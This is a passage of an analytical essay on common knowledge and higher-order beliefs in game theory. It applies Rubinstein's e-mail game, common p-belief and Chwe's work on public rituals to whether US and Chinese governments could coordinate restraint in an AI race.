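Officials may also fail to discover their shared preference for restraint because nobody presents it as an option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built, and it favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. A briefing on AI that compared only winning, losing and a close race would have the same gap, and the officials who read it would have no occasion to say that they preferred restraint.

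### Do governments think this way?

All of this assumes that governments reason a good deal, and the third-order error in particular may seem far-fetched. Few cabinets have probably discussed what the other side thinks they think about its trust in them. Officials might instead ask what the rival is likely to do, perhaps consider how it sees them, and stop there.

Some evidence suggests that people reason past the first level. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* reports a survey experiment on resolve, a state's willingness to stand firm in a crisis. The participants were "quasi-elites", a group meant to resemble real decision-makers more closely than the general public does. If one side comes to believe that its opponent is more resolved, its own resolve may weaken, and the opponent may grow bolder because it expects this. Higher-order beliefs of this sort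 accounted for 40% to 70% of the effect of a reputation for resolve. However, the participants were answering questions about a crisis and may have reflected more than busy officials would. The experiment also doesn't show that anyone reasons four or five levels up.

If governments reason only a step or two ahead, a standard model of their choices starts with a guess about what an unthinking rival would do. The shallowest reasoner chooses its best reply to that guess, a slightly deeper one chooses its best reply to the shallowest, and so on. In the race example, the best reply to racing is to race and the best reply to restraint is to restrain, so every deeper reasoner makes the same choice as the shallowest. If the starting guess puts the chance of restraint below two-thirds, a government will race however many steps ahead it reasons.

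Limited reasoning therefore removes the third-order error but makes the outcome depend on the starting guess. Officials who start by assuming that the rival is racing will race without any elaborate theory of its beliefs. Limited reasoning also doesn't remove plain distrust. B's 60% estimate makes B race whether or not A can foresee it, and if A can't, A will hold back and get 0.

Deeper reasoning doesn't always help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a four-move game in which two players take turns to continue or stop. If they could trust each other to continue every time, each would expect to get 3. But the last player would gain by stopping at the final move, so the other would stop just before that, and so on back to the start. The first player therefore stops at once, and each gets 1. Working this out takes fourth-order knowledge, so players who lack it might end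 up better off. However, this result depends on the temptation to stop at the last move, which two conditional restrainers don't have.

A more serious objection is that governments may plan for what a rival can do and largely ignore what it wants. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, whom Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote, starts from the assumption that states "can never be certain about other states' intentions", and thinks great powers therefore fear each other and try to gain as much power as they can. Jervis's reason for such caution is that leaders can't bind their successors, which is much like the type shift problem. A government that always plans for the worst behaves like a committed racer, even if it would much prefer joint restraint. Two such governments would race even if neither was mistaken about the other's beliefs.

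But governments plan around each other's intentions as well as capabilities. Jervis notes that after Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other built more arms, which was possible only because each had formed a view of the other's intentions. Intentions seem to count for less between rivals than between allies. That is a reason to expect a high threshold for trust between the United States and China, but not to expect trust to be irrelevant.

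How much a government has to trust its rival also depends on how badly it would suffer if the rival cheated. Jervis argues that a state that could withstand being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States had this margin of safety, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. In the race example, suppose that holding back while the other side races is worth 1 instead of 0, perhaps because the restrained side would have time to catch up. The restraint threshold then falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Each failure in the worked example began with a real or imagined estimate of 60%, which would now be enough for restraint.

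## How close to common knowledge two rivals must come

A mistake at any level of belief can start a race between two governments that both want restraint. Common knowledge would rule out all such mistakes, but it seems to require infinitely many beliefs, and officials have finite minds. Two standard accounts explain how people might have it anyway. Restraint may also not require full common knowledge, although some kinds of reassurance that look nearly as good help very little.

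### Two accounts of common knowledge

The philosopher David Lewis analysed common knowledge in his 1969 book *Convention*. He started from something both sides can observe, a public basis for whatever they go on to infer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his conditions:

- Each side has reason to believe that the basis holds.
- The basis gives each side reason to believe that the other side has reason to believe this too.
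- The basis gives each side reason to believe some further fact.

The two sides must also share standards of reasoning and background information, and know that they do. The further fact is then common knowledge.

Suppose the American and Chinese leaders sign a limit on AI training at the same table. Each sees the signing and sees that the other sees it. The signing also gives each of them reason to believe that both have accepted the limit. Since China reasons as the United States does, the United States can infer that China has drawn this conclusion, that China expects the United States to have drawn it, and so on indefinitely. Lewis's infinite hierarchy consists of reasons to believe, which finite minds can have without working through each one. He later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what the two sides share might not be knowledge, or even true.

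The hard part for rivals is sharing standards and background. Each side could see that the other had seen Nancy Pelosi land in Taiwan, but the two sides interpreted the visit differently, so its meaning did not become common knowledge.

The economist Robert Aumann gave a different account in 1976. He listed the possible situations and grouped together those that a given side can't tell apart. This grouping is the side's information partition. A side knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation that the side can't tell apart from the actual one.

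For example, suppose the danger from advanced AI runs from 1 to 4, and joint restraint can be stable only if the danger is at least 2. The two governments run different safety tests, neither of them perfect:

| Actual danger | What the US thinks possible | What China thinks possible |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| **2** | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| **3** | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| **4** | 3 or 4 | 4 |

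Suppose the danger is 4, the highest level on the scale. Both governments know that it is at least 2, and each knows that the other knows this. But the United States can't rule out a danger of 3. If it were 3, China would think it might be 2, and at 2 the United States would think it might be 1. So mutual knowledge fails at the third level, because the United States doesn't know that China knows that the United States knows the danger is at least 2.

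Aumann's test is to start from the actual situation, move to any situation that at least one side can't distinguish from it, and repeat from there. A fact is common knowledge only if it is true in every situation reached this way. Here the path runs from 4 to 3 to 2 to 1, where the fact is false.

Suppose a scientific panel that both governments trust announces, with both in the room, that the danger is at least 2. Each government already knew this, but the announcement removes 1 from the list, so the path stops at 2 and the fact becomes common knowledge.

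Aumann's method assumes that each government knows how the other's tests work, since otherwise neither could draw up the table. Lewis's account requires only the shared reasoning, not the table. The economists Cubitt and Sugden, whom the encyclopedia cites, think the two accounts can't be reconciled.

### The electronic mail game

In the table, three steps of doubt led back to a situation where racing is the better choice. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that a much longer chain of doubt can do as much harm. His argument also works with the payoffs of the race.

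Suppose the danger is equally likely to be high or low. If it is high, both governments have the assurance-game payoffs, and if it is low, they are in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Only the United States learns which game it is. If it is the assurance game, an American computer automatically sends a message to Beijing. A Chinese computer automatically confirms it, the American computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Officials on each side see how many messages their own computer has sent.

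The argument goes up one message at a time:

1. If the American computer has sent nothing, the game is the dilemma, so the United States races.
2. If China has received nothing, the likeliest reason is that the United States sent nothing. With ε at 10%, the probability of that is 91%. The United States would then be racing, so China races too.
3. Suppose the United States has sent one message and heard nothing back. Either its message got lost, which had probability ε, or the message arrived and the confirmation got lost, which had probability (1 − ε)ε.

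The probability that the American message was the one that failed is therefore

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε)

The probability that the message failed is always more than one half, and it is about 53% when ε is 10%. If the message failed, China received nothing and will race, so the probability of Chinese restraint is at most 47%. That is below the restraint threshold of 2/3, so the United States races even though it knows that both sides are in an assurance game.

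China is in the same position if it receives one message, confirms it and hears no more. There is a 53% chance that its confirmation got lost, in which case the United States has one unconfirmed message and races. China therefore races too. The same calculation applies after any number of messages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* shows in general that if both sides race at one message count, the side whose latest message is unconfirmed will race at the next. With ε at 1%, the computers would send about 100 messages on average before one got lost. Each government would know that restraint could work, know that the other knew it, and so on for dozens of levels, but both would still race.

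The argument works only if the governments might be in a prisoner's dilemma, because only then is a government certain to race whatever it expects its rival to do. The threshold must also be at least 1/2, because a side without confirmation can always be almost 50% sure that its rival will hold back. If a joint race in the assurance game were worth only 0.5 to each side instead of 2, the threshold would be 1/3, and the United States could hold back after sending a single message.

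### What the game implies for back channels

Diplomats often use private channels to reassure a rival, but in the e-mail game more rounds of reassurance can be worse than fewer. Suppose the two governments agree in advance that the channel will carry one message and no confirmation. With ε at 10%, the United States is 90% sure that its message arrived, and if China receives the message, it knows that the United States sent it. Both can then hold back, and they will do so 90% of the time when restraint is possible.

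If the agreed procedure also includes a confirmation, an American government that doesn't receive one will put the chance that China received the first message at only 47%, and will race. Both governments then hold back only if both messages arrive, which happens 81% of the time. With five messages the chance that both hold back falls to 59%, and with no agreed last message it falls to zero. So a back channel should have a short procedure with a definite end.

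These computers send messages automatically and only when they are true, whereas officials can lie and choose whether to reply. Sbardolini (2024), in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, cites a result by Binmore and Samuelson that players who choose whether to send messages, or pay to send them, can coordinate after a finite number of messages. However, *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion holds under more realistic timing, and that it may also hold when players choose strategically whether to communicate. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether people could coordinate through a channel they run themselves.

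Uncertain delays hinder coordination less than lost messages do. On the standard definition, a fact can become common knowledge only if both sides learn it at the same instant, so even a video call with a variable lag could not create it. In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) propose a definition without this requirement, based on what the sender knows when sending a message and what the receiver knows when receiving it. In their example, two generals want to attack at sundown and need an hour to prepare. Around noon, one sends an emissary who is certain to arrive but may take one to two hours. Neither general ever knows exactly when the message arrived, but both can prepare in time and count on the other to do so.

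Gonczarowski and Moses treat the e-mail game as a separate problem. In that game, the players lack common knowledge in practice as well as formally, because a message might never arrive. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would therefore benefit more from guaranteed delivery than from faster delivery.

### Common p-belief

With the example payoffs, a government needs to be only two-thirds sure of its rival. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet worked out in 1989 what happens to common knowledge when a probability p replaces certainty. Their definitions, which Krafft, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination*, restate, have three parts:

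- A side p-believes something if it thinks the probability is at least p.
- An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, both sides p-believe that it has happened.
- A fact is common p-belief if a p-evident event has happened and both sides p-believe the fact whenever that event happens.

Monderer and Samet proved that this is equivalent to the infinite hierarchy of beliefs in which both sides p-believe the fact, both p-believe that both p-believe it, and so on.

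Suppose the two governments issue a joint statement about the danger, which they would do only if the game were an assurance game. Each government independently has a 10% chance of dismissing the statement as propaganda. A government that takes it seriously is sure that the game is an assurance game, and 90% sure that the other government takes the statement seriously too. The event "both take it seriously" is therefore 0.9-evident.

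If each government plans to hold back when it takes the statement seriously and to race when it doesn't, neither has a reason to abandon the plan. A government that takes the statement seriously expects 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 from restraint and 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.9 from racing. The plan works as long as the chance of dismissal is at most one in three, so p must be at least 2/3.

The 90% stays the same at every level. If China takes the statement seriously, it is automatically 90% sure that the United States does too, so the American estimate of whether China takes it seriously also covers all the higher levels. The e-mail game has no event with this property. However many confirmations arrive, common p-belief never exceeds (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), which is less than one half. A public statement that each side has a 10% chance of dismissing can therefore support restraint when a private exchange that loses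 1% of its messages can't.

High common p-belief doesn't guarantee restraint, because joint racing is still an equilibrium. The plan also fails to protect one government 18% of the time, when that government takes the statement seriously and the other doesn't.

The required p also depends on how sure the governments are about which game they are playing. Suppose a government that takes the statement seriously still sees a 10% chance that the game is the prisoner's dilemma. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth 3.2 on average instead of 3, and the required p rises from 67% to about 71%.

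Krafft and colleagues study a game more like Chwe's bus, where the safe choice pays the same whatever the other player does. If the safe choice pays c, successful coordination pays a and a failed attempt pays b, the threshold is (c − b)/(a − b), which is 2/3 for the bus. They assume that attempting to coordinate is always worse than playing safe when conditions are bad. They compared four models of behaviour with data from earlier experiments. In the model that fit best, people don't apply a sharp threshold. Someone who perceives common 0.7-belief, for instance, tries to coordinate 70% of the time. If officials behave like this, each increase in common belief would make restraint somewhat more likely, even below the 2/3 threshold.

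### What people do with deep but finite knowledge

Most people don't reason as Rubinstein's players do. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020), Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet tested 802 people on a game with a similar structure. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own arrival time. They want to meet in the canteen if both arrive before 9:00. If either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go straight to their offices. The worst result is for one to go to the canteen and the other to the office.

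Someone who arrives at 8:50 doesn't know whether the colleague came at 8:40 or will come at 9:00, so the office is safer. But then someone who arrives at 8:40 has to worry that the colleague will arrive at 8:50 and choose the office. The same reasoning applies at 8:30, 8:20 and 8:10. The two can eliminate the risk of a mismatch only if both always go to the office.

Bolander and colleagues recruited 680 players online, who each started with a $10 bonus and played up to ten rounds. In each round, players also said how confident they were that the other player had made the same choice. Very confident players lost only a cent or two each if their choices matched, but could lose $9.21 if they didn't. Two players who always chose the office with full confidence would each have kept $9.80. The online players kept $2.36 on average, and only 14% of pairs finished all ten rounds with any bonus left.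 In Denmark, 122 students played up to 30 rounds without cash rewards and did only slightly better.

Players went to the canteen about 90% of the time when they arrived at 8:40 and about half the time when they arrived at 8:50. When both players in a pair arrived before 8:50, they met in the canteen more than 80% of the time. When one of them arrived at 8:50, they went to different places almost half the time. Repeated losses barely changed players' choices.

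Afterwards, the players imagined agreeing in advance on a time at which it would be safe to go to the canteen. Fewer than 4% correctly answered that no such time exists. And 89% said that if they arrived at 8:10, it would be common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00, although someone who arrives at 8:10 has only four levels of shared knowledge. Bolander and colleagues acknowledge that some players may have understood "common knowledge" in its looser everyday sense, but the players' choices and confidence also fit the mistake of taking shared knowledge for common knowledge.

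De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, found a milder version of it. Participants read about two people who both knew of an event, but one had learned of it without the other knowing. In 23.3% of cases, participants still judged that endlessly nested beliefs were justified.

Officials who make this mistake might think a few rounds of private assurances had settled everything, and hold back while the other side still had doubts. This could harm a government more than it harmed the canteen players, because a mismatch in the canteen game hurts both players, whereas in the race example the side that holds back alone gets 0 and its rival gets 3.

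But trusting behaviour is sometimes reasonable. If a player arrives at 8:40, their colleague arrives at either 8:30 or 8:50. Colleagues who arrive at 8:30 almost always go to the canteen, and those who arrive at 8:50 go about half the time, so the player has up to a 75% chance of company. That would be enough for restraint in the race. Following the full induction makes sense only if the colleague follows it too.

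### Is common knowledge needed at all?

In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman (2017) builds a general criticism on this point. Rubinstein's players race after a hundred messages only because it is common knowledge that they are all rational, and Lederman thinks we should reject this assumption. He imagines two generals telling their queen why they didn't attack, "with only seventeen messages, we just weren't ready to attack". He notes that in experiments on similar games, many people do try to coordinate after a few messages.

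He thinks confusion about levels of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. A general might understand exactly which level is missing and still reason that any sensible person would attack after three messages, so the other general will too.

Lederman gives a numerical example of how a little doubt about rationality can stop the induction. His payoffs differ from those of the race, but they also require a player to be two-thirds sure that the other will cooperate. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost. A player who has received a message and confirmed it thinks there is a 60% chance that the other is a bold type, who cooperates after sending one message even though that isn't rational, and a 40% chance that the other is a cautious type, who cooperates only after sending two. The chance that the confirmation arrived and prompted a second message is 47%. The probability that the other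 cooperates is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.47, or about 79%, which is high enough to make cooperating rational. The other player doesn't have to be bold, as long as each player thinks it likely enough that the other is bold, or that the other thinks so, and so on up to some finite level.

A comment on the LessWrong post *Contra Common Knowledge* suggests another way out, which is to stop counting. Suppose both governments treat five or more messages as "enough". If ε is 10%, an American government that has sent at least five can be 90% sure that China has too, and a Chinese government that has sent at least five can be certain that the United States has. Both can then hold back. But this works only while nobody looks at the exact number. An American official who checked and found that the United States had sent exactly five would be back to being 47% sure that China had sent five.

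In a second paper, *Uncommon Knowledge* (2017), Lederman argues that people never have common knowledge, even of what is in plain view. In his example, two contestants in a game show, both ideal reasoners, look at a sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. If the mast is taller than 100 cm and both press a button, each wins $1,000. If only one presses, that person pays $100. Both should obviously press.

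But neither contestant knows exactly how tall the mast looks to the other. If it looks 300 cm tall to one, that contestant can't rule out that it looks 3% shorter, 291 cm, to the other. If it did look 291 cm tall to the second contestant, the second couldn't rule out that it looked about 282 cm to the first. After 37 such steps, the height falls below 100 cm. So although anyone can see that the mast is taller than 100 cm, this isn't common knowledge.

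Lederman therefore distinguishes common knowledge from public information. Public information is what is out in the open between people, such as the height of the mast or the words of a treaty both sides have signed. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Many theorists have assumed that public information always produces common knowledge, at least among ideal reasoners, and he thinks the sailboat example shows they are wrong. People press the button because they have learned from experience that others do their part when an outcome is obviously best for everyone.

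He is also sceptical of common p-belief as a replacement. He argues that the results that make it look important assume common certainty about other matters, such as the payoffs and each player's rationality. The joint-statement example above has this weakness, since it assumes that both governments know the payoffs and that each knows the other does. In a real race, they might disagree even about which game they are playing.

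Sbardolini replies that Lederman is right about ordinary people but wrong about ideally rational ones. He argues that ideal reasoners know how things appear to each other, so they can have common knowledge. He concludes that they are a different kind of being from us, not a simplified version of us. A frictionless plane is a good simplification because real surfaces behave more like it as friction falls. In the e-mail game, by contrast, more messages bring the players no closer to what they would do with common knowledge. Models that assume common knowledge can therefore explain how ideal reasoners could coordinate, but they don't predict what ordinary people will do.

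This preserves the theory but gives up much of its use for forecasting. If Sbardolini is right, we can't infer from the e-mail game that real governments would race after a hundred confirmations. He also describes the experimental evidence on the game as indecisive.

Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, defend Lewis in another way. They accept that the contestants lack infinitely many levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge. But they read Lewis's account as a theory of what makes an event public, and on that reading the height of the mast can be common knowledge in his sense. This account fits what diplomats need, because a signing ceremony can give both governments good reason to expect restraint from each other, whether or not anyone could reason through 37 of those levels.

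All sides of this dispute can agree that a government should hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will, but they disagree about where that confidence comes from. Lederman's answer is experience of similar situations, which works well for pedestrians who pass each other on a pavement thousands of times. The United States and China have little experience of restraining AI together, and each can point to past agreements it thinks the other broke, so they would have to rely more on events that both can see.

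## How public events create common knowledge

Chwe's book *Rational Ritual*, which tells the story of the two riders on the bus, is about events that both sides can see. He argues that ceremonies, rallies and broadcasts help people act together because everyone who takes part can see that others are taking part too. People are more willing to obey a ruler or join a revolt if others do the same, so rulers and rebels both need occasions when large numbers of people can see one another.

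One of his examples is the price of bread in Egypt. When Anwar Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, major riots followed. The government then gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could notice that their own loaf had shrunk or tasted different, but they couldn't tell how many others had noticed. But when the price goes up, everyone knows that everyone else is paying more.

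### Publicity and content

Chwe distinguishes a message's content from its publicity, which is how well its recipients know that others have received it too. During the 1996 Republican primaries, Bob Dole's campaign paid for more than ten thousand phone calls to Iowa voters attacking a rival's tax plan. A spokesperson said the calls only mirrored the campaign's television commercials. Even if the words were the same, a voter who got a call had little idea whether anyone else had, whereas television viewers know that other people are watching.

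A public statement can matter even when its content is already widely known. When the Chilean politician Ricardo Lagos accused General Pinochet of torture and assassination on live national television, thousands of Chileans had been saying much the same in private for fifteen years. The broadcast let each of them know that the others had heard the accusation made openly.

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz explained royal progresses, the ceremonial journeys of monarchs around their countries, mainly by their symbols, such as the townsmen who dressed up as the virtues in Elizabeth I's England. Chwe objects that this takes the huge crowds for granted. A monarch who travels can reach many more people than could gather in one place, and each onlooker knows that people further along the route will see the same thing. He made the point more simply with the remark "You'd never have a wedding by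 just sending a fax to everybody" in an interview for The New York Times' *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities* (2002).

The content of a public event still affects what the crowd does. In the public executions that Michel Foucault described, the authorities gathered a crowd to frighten it, but the crowd sometimes rescued the condemned man, so the same gathering could support the state or a riot against it.

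### Repetition, circles and networks

Rituals are repetitive. A listener who hears a phrase repeatedly learns both the message and that other people have probably heard it. A fixed order of words also helps, because someone whose attention wanders can still work out what everyone else has heard.

When an event repeats for years, people can coordinate around it without an announcement. Churches in Leipzig, East Germany, began holding peace prayers every Monday afternoon in 1982. For years the demonstrations linked to them drew fewer than 1,000 people, but by 1989 many people knew that a crowd would come out of the churches at about six o'clock. People who wanted to protest therefore knew where and when to find each other, and in October 1989 as many as 325,000 came.

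Seating also affects what an audience knows. The architect of the city hall in Fort Worth, Texas, arranged the seats in circles so that members of the public could see the council and also one another's reactions. Chwe compares this to eye contact for a large group. Two governments watching the same speech on separate screens are more like people sitting in rows, since each sees the speaker but not the other's reaction.

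In social networks, news travels fastest through weak links, which connect people to acquaintances who mostly don't know each other. But studies of collective action often find that strong links, between close friends whose friends also know each other, do more to get people to take part. Chwe explains why with an example of four people. Each is willing to act if at least three of the four do, and each tells only their direct contacts that they are willing.

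- In a square, each person has two contacts, who don't know each other. Everyone learns that three people are willing, which is enough. But nobody knows what their contacts have heard from the person on the far side, so nobody can count on them, and nobody acts.
- In a kite, three people are all in contact with one another, and the fourth is in contact with only one of them. Each of the three knows that the other two are willing and that they know it of each other, so those three act.

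Both networks have four links. For AI, this suggests that a small group of American and Chinese officials who all know one another could do more for coordination than the same number of separate contacts.

The evidence from real networks is less clear. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied volunteers for the 1964 Freedom Summer, a civil rights campaign in Mississippi. People with a strong link to another potential participant were more likely to take part, while a weak link made no difference. But the association with strong links disappeared when McAdam and a colleague controlled for membership in organisations such as churches and civil rights groups. Chwe suggests that strong links and membership may both be signs of belonging to a group whose willingness to take part is common knowledge. That is plausible, but the influence of close friends could produce the same pattern. Chwe proposes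 asking participants whether the friends who joined them also knew each other.

### What advertisers pay for publicity

If common knowledge is valuable, someone should be willing to pay for it. Chwe looks for evidence in television advertising, especially during the Super Bowl, the American football final and the most popular regular programme on US television. Some products are worth more to a buyer if other people buy them too. When Apple introduced the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl, it was incompatible with every other personal computer, so buyers had reason to care how many other people would buy one. Viewers of the commercial learned about the computer and also knew that a vast audience had heard about it. Discover bought six commercials during the 1986 Super Bowl to launch a credit card, which shops would accept only if enough customers carried it.

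Chwe lists the products advertised during the Super Bowl from 1989 to 2000. Of the 550 commercials, 303 were for beer, soft drinks, cars, films, or clothing and shoes, which people tend to use or talk about with others. Batteries, motor oil and breakfast cereal had two commercials each.

His price data come from ordinary network television rather than the Super Bowl and cover 119 brands advertised on ABC, CBS and NBC in October 1988, February 1989 and July 1989. He calls a product social if people are more likely to buy it when others do.

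| | Number of brands | Average audience per commercial | Average cost per thousand households |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Social products** | 18 | 7.1 million households | $10.20 |
| **Other products** | 101 | 5.6 million households | $5.40 |

So advertisers of social products chose more popular programmes and paid almost twice as much to reach each household. Much of the price difference reflects who was watching, since advertisers pay extra to reach groups such as people with high incomes. Social products cost an extra $4.29 per thousand households to advertise in a regression that left out audience characteristics. When Chwe adjusted for those characteristics and for how many households saw the campaign at least once, the extra cost fell to $1.17, or around 20%.

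Popular programmes could also be expensive because viewers remember the commercials better or because networks have more bargaining power. But Chwe sees no obvious reason why those advantages would matter more to a brewer than to a battery maker. The sample is the weakest part of the evidence. Thirteen of the 18 social brands are beers, and Chwe acknowledges that the premium may be for reaching beer drinkers. The prices are also estimates based on the networks' reports rather than actual transactions.

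Advertisers may pay for publicity to impress people, even when nobody needs to coordinate. Master Lock advertised during the Super Bowl for twenty years in a row, although few people care which lock their neighbours buy. Buyers do care whether thieves have heard that the lock is tough. Governments that show off their military technology may have a similar motive.

### Messengers and loudspeakers

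Advertising data can't show what an audience is thinking, so psychologists have tested the idea more directly. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) asked people to choose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a higher one, which they got only if the partner also chose to work together. The research included four experiments with 1,033 participants in all, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

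Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) describes the set-up. One player was a butcher who could make hot dogs, and the other a baker who could make buns. The researchers varied what players knew about the chance to earn more by working together:

- With private knowledge, a player knew about the opportunity but not whether the partner did.
- With shared knowledge, a player also knew that the partner knew. In a deeper version, the player knew that the partner knew that the player knew.
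- With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the opportunity to both.

According to lead author Kyle Thomas, about 15% of people tried to cooperate when they had private knowledge, about 50% when they had shared knowledge and about 85% when they had common knowledge.

These differences would be enough to change the outcome of the race example, since 85% is above the two-thirds threshold for restraint and 50% is below it. This is only an illustration, because the market game had different payoffs and far lower stakes.

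The participants played online, so the excitement of being in a crowd can't explain the result. This matters because one rival explanation of rituals is that they work by stirring up shared emotion. Chwe accepts that emotion plays a part, but notes that people can feel united by singing a national anthem alone if they know others are singing it too.

The market players were more cautious than the canteen players described earlier, most of whom treated a few levels of shared knowledge as common knowledge. This may be because the market players were told what their partners knew, while the canteen players had to work it out from arrival times.

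Later work supports the main finding. A 2019 review by De Freitas and colleagues, *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life*, reports that people also distinguish common knowledge from shared or private knowledge in situations such as innuendo and deciding whether to help a stranger. It summarises stag hunt experiments in which people were more willing to coordinate after a public smoke signal than after a series of one-way messages.

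But people might respond to a public signal without thinking about anyone's beliefs. Corals, which have no beliefs, release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon. De Freitas and colleagues therefore asked people directly what characters in a story or video had reason to believe. In one video, two security guards see a coffee spill in a library. When the guards see it in full view of each other, 89.5% of participants agreed that beliefs about beliefs were justified to any depth. When each guard sees it from a hidden spot, only 17.5% agreed. The samples were small (60 people in the first study and 57 in the second), and participants were judging fictional characters, not choosing whether to cooperate. Steven Pinker is an author of all three papers, so this isn't independent replication.

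Pinker has since applied the idea much more widely in his 2025 book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...*. In *From Game Theory to Gossip*, he presents the book as a guide to coordination in everyday life. Maier (2025), in *Steven Pinker — the problem with ‘common knowledge’*, lists bank runs, stock market bubbles and nuclear deterrents among its subjects. According to Skeptic's *The Power of Common Knowledge*, the book also covers how people try to avoid common knowledge through veiled threats, polite hypocrisy and the pretences of diplomacy.

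Chwe gives the example of a hotel butler who walks in on a naked woman and says loudly, "Pardon me, sir." She may suspect that he saw her, but he has avoided making it common knowledge. Rival governments may also want to avoid common knowledge. Each may know about the other's secret AI project but find negotiating easier if neither has to respond in public.

### A soap opera in Oaxaca

*How Does Media Influence Social Norms* (Arias 2018) reports the best field test, conducted in San Bartolomé Quialana, a village of about 2,500 people in the Mexican state of Oaxaca. In 2013, Arias worked with UNESCO on an audio soap opera meant to discourage violence against women. The 57-minute program followed a loving husband who gradually became violent. It also included the message that the citizens of Quialana believed beating women was wrong.

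The village had a loudspeaker on top of the town hall, but hills kept the sound from reaching some homes. Arias used this to create four groups:

- Some households within range of the loudspeaker received a random invitation to hear the broadcast together in a cafeteria.
- The other households within range could hear it from home.
- Some households out of range, also chosen at random, received the soap opera on a CD to play privately.
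- The remaining households out of range received nothing.

Over the next few days, a survey reached 340 people in 200 households. The table compares the first three groups with the households that received nothing, after adjusting for age, sex, education and distance from the town hall. Results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary, or in percentage points.

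| Outcome | Invited to meeting | Loudspeaker only | Private CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thinks the community sees violence as a serious problem** | +0.63 SD | +0.43 SD | −0.14 SD |
| **Says that violence against women happens in the village** | +0.29 SD | +0.42 SD | −0.10 SD |
| **Expects the next generation of men to be less violent** | −0.23 SD | −0.20 SD | +0.17 SD |
| **Would teach a child that men should share the chores** | +9 points | +3 points | −6 points |
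| **Would intervene or call the police** | +14 points | +10 points | −4 points |
| **Signed a petition for a support group** | +16 points | +1 point | −3 points |
| **All six outcomes combined** | +0.35 SD | +0.19 SD | −0.12 SD |

None of the CD effects is statistically distinguishable from zero. In a separate comparison of the meeting and CD groups alone, people invited to the meeting scored 0.50 SD higher on the combined measure, or 0.39 SD without the adjustments.

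Only about one in four invited households went to the cafeteria. Many others reportedly listened from home, like the uninvited households. But they had learned from the invitation that there would be a gathering, which may be why they were more willing to sign the petition.

Chwe discusses the study in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* (2015), an essay that appeared under Henry Farrell's byline, and concludes that the soap opera seemed to work only when people knew that others had heard it. The evidence supports this conclusion but isn't conclusive. Arias assigned the invitations and CDs at random, but the hills determined who could hear the loudspeaker, so the comparison between public and private listening assumes that the two parts of the village were otherwise alike. Household data supported this assumption, though unmeasured differences remain possible. People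 may also have discussed the soap opera after the meeting. The combined effect of the loudspeaker alone is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The villagers who heard the soap opera in public also became more pessimistic about the future. Arias suggests that they may have learned both that the community rejected violence and that violence was common there. Or they may have expected a backlash from violent men. The data don't show which explanation is right. If the first one is, a public warning against an AI race could have a similar side effect by making it common knowledge that a race is under way.

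### When publicity makes things worse

Publicity can sustain a harmful custom. Chwe's 2015 essay describes the political scientist Gerry Mackie's account of footbinding in China. Families bound their daughters' feet because other families did, and a girl with unbound feet would have had great difficulty marrying. The custom lasted over a thousand years, then collapsed within a generation after families joined societies whose members publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Joint racing could persist for the same reason footbinding did, even if both governments disliked it.

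People may also rely too much on public information. Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr (2023), who model how social norms change, note that people give it extra weight because it helps them conform to what others do. Suppose a famous report wrongly claims that China is racing, and American officials don't believe it because they have better private evidence. If they think Chinese officials expect them to believe it, they will expect China to prepare for an American race, and so they may race even though neither government believes the report.

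Chwe says that communication solves coordination problems without changing what people want. It can't solve a prisoner's dilemma in the same way. In most of his examples, audience members also have little reason to deceive each other. Someone who promises to attend a protest rarely gains by tricking others into going without them. But an actor committed to racing has a strong incentive to join a public pledge of restraint and then break it.

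Sometimes the deception comes from a third party. Chwe retells an episode from Richard Wright's autobiographical *Black Boy*, in which a white foreman tells Wright that another Black worker, Harrison, is waiting for him with a knife. The foreman tells Harrison a similar story about Wright. Neither man is angry, but Harrison arms himself. They discover the lie only because Wright ignores the foreman's advice and talks to Harrison directly. People who would profit from an AI race could similarly tell each government alarming stories about the other.

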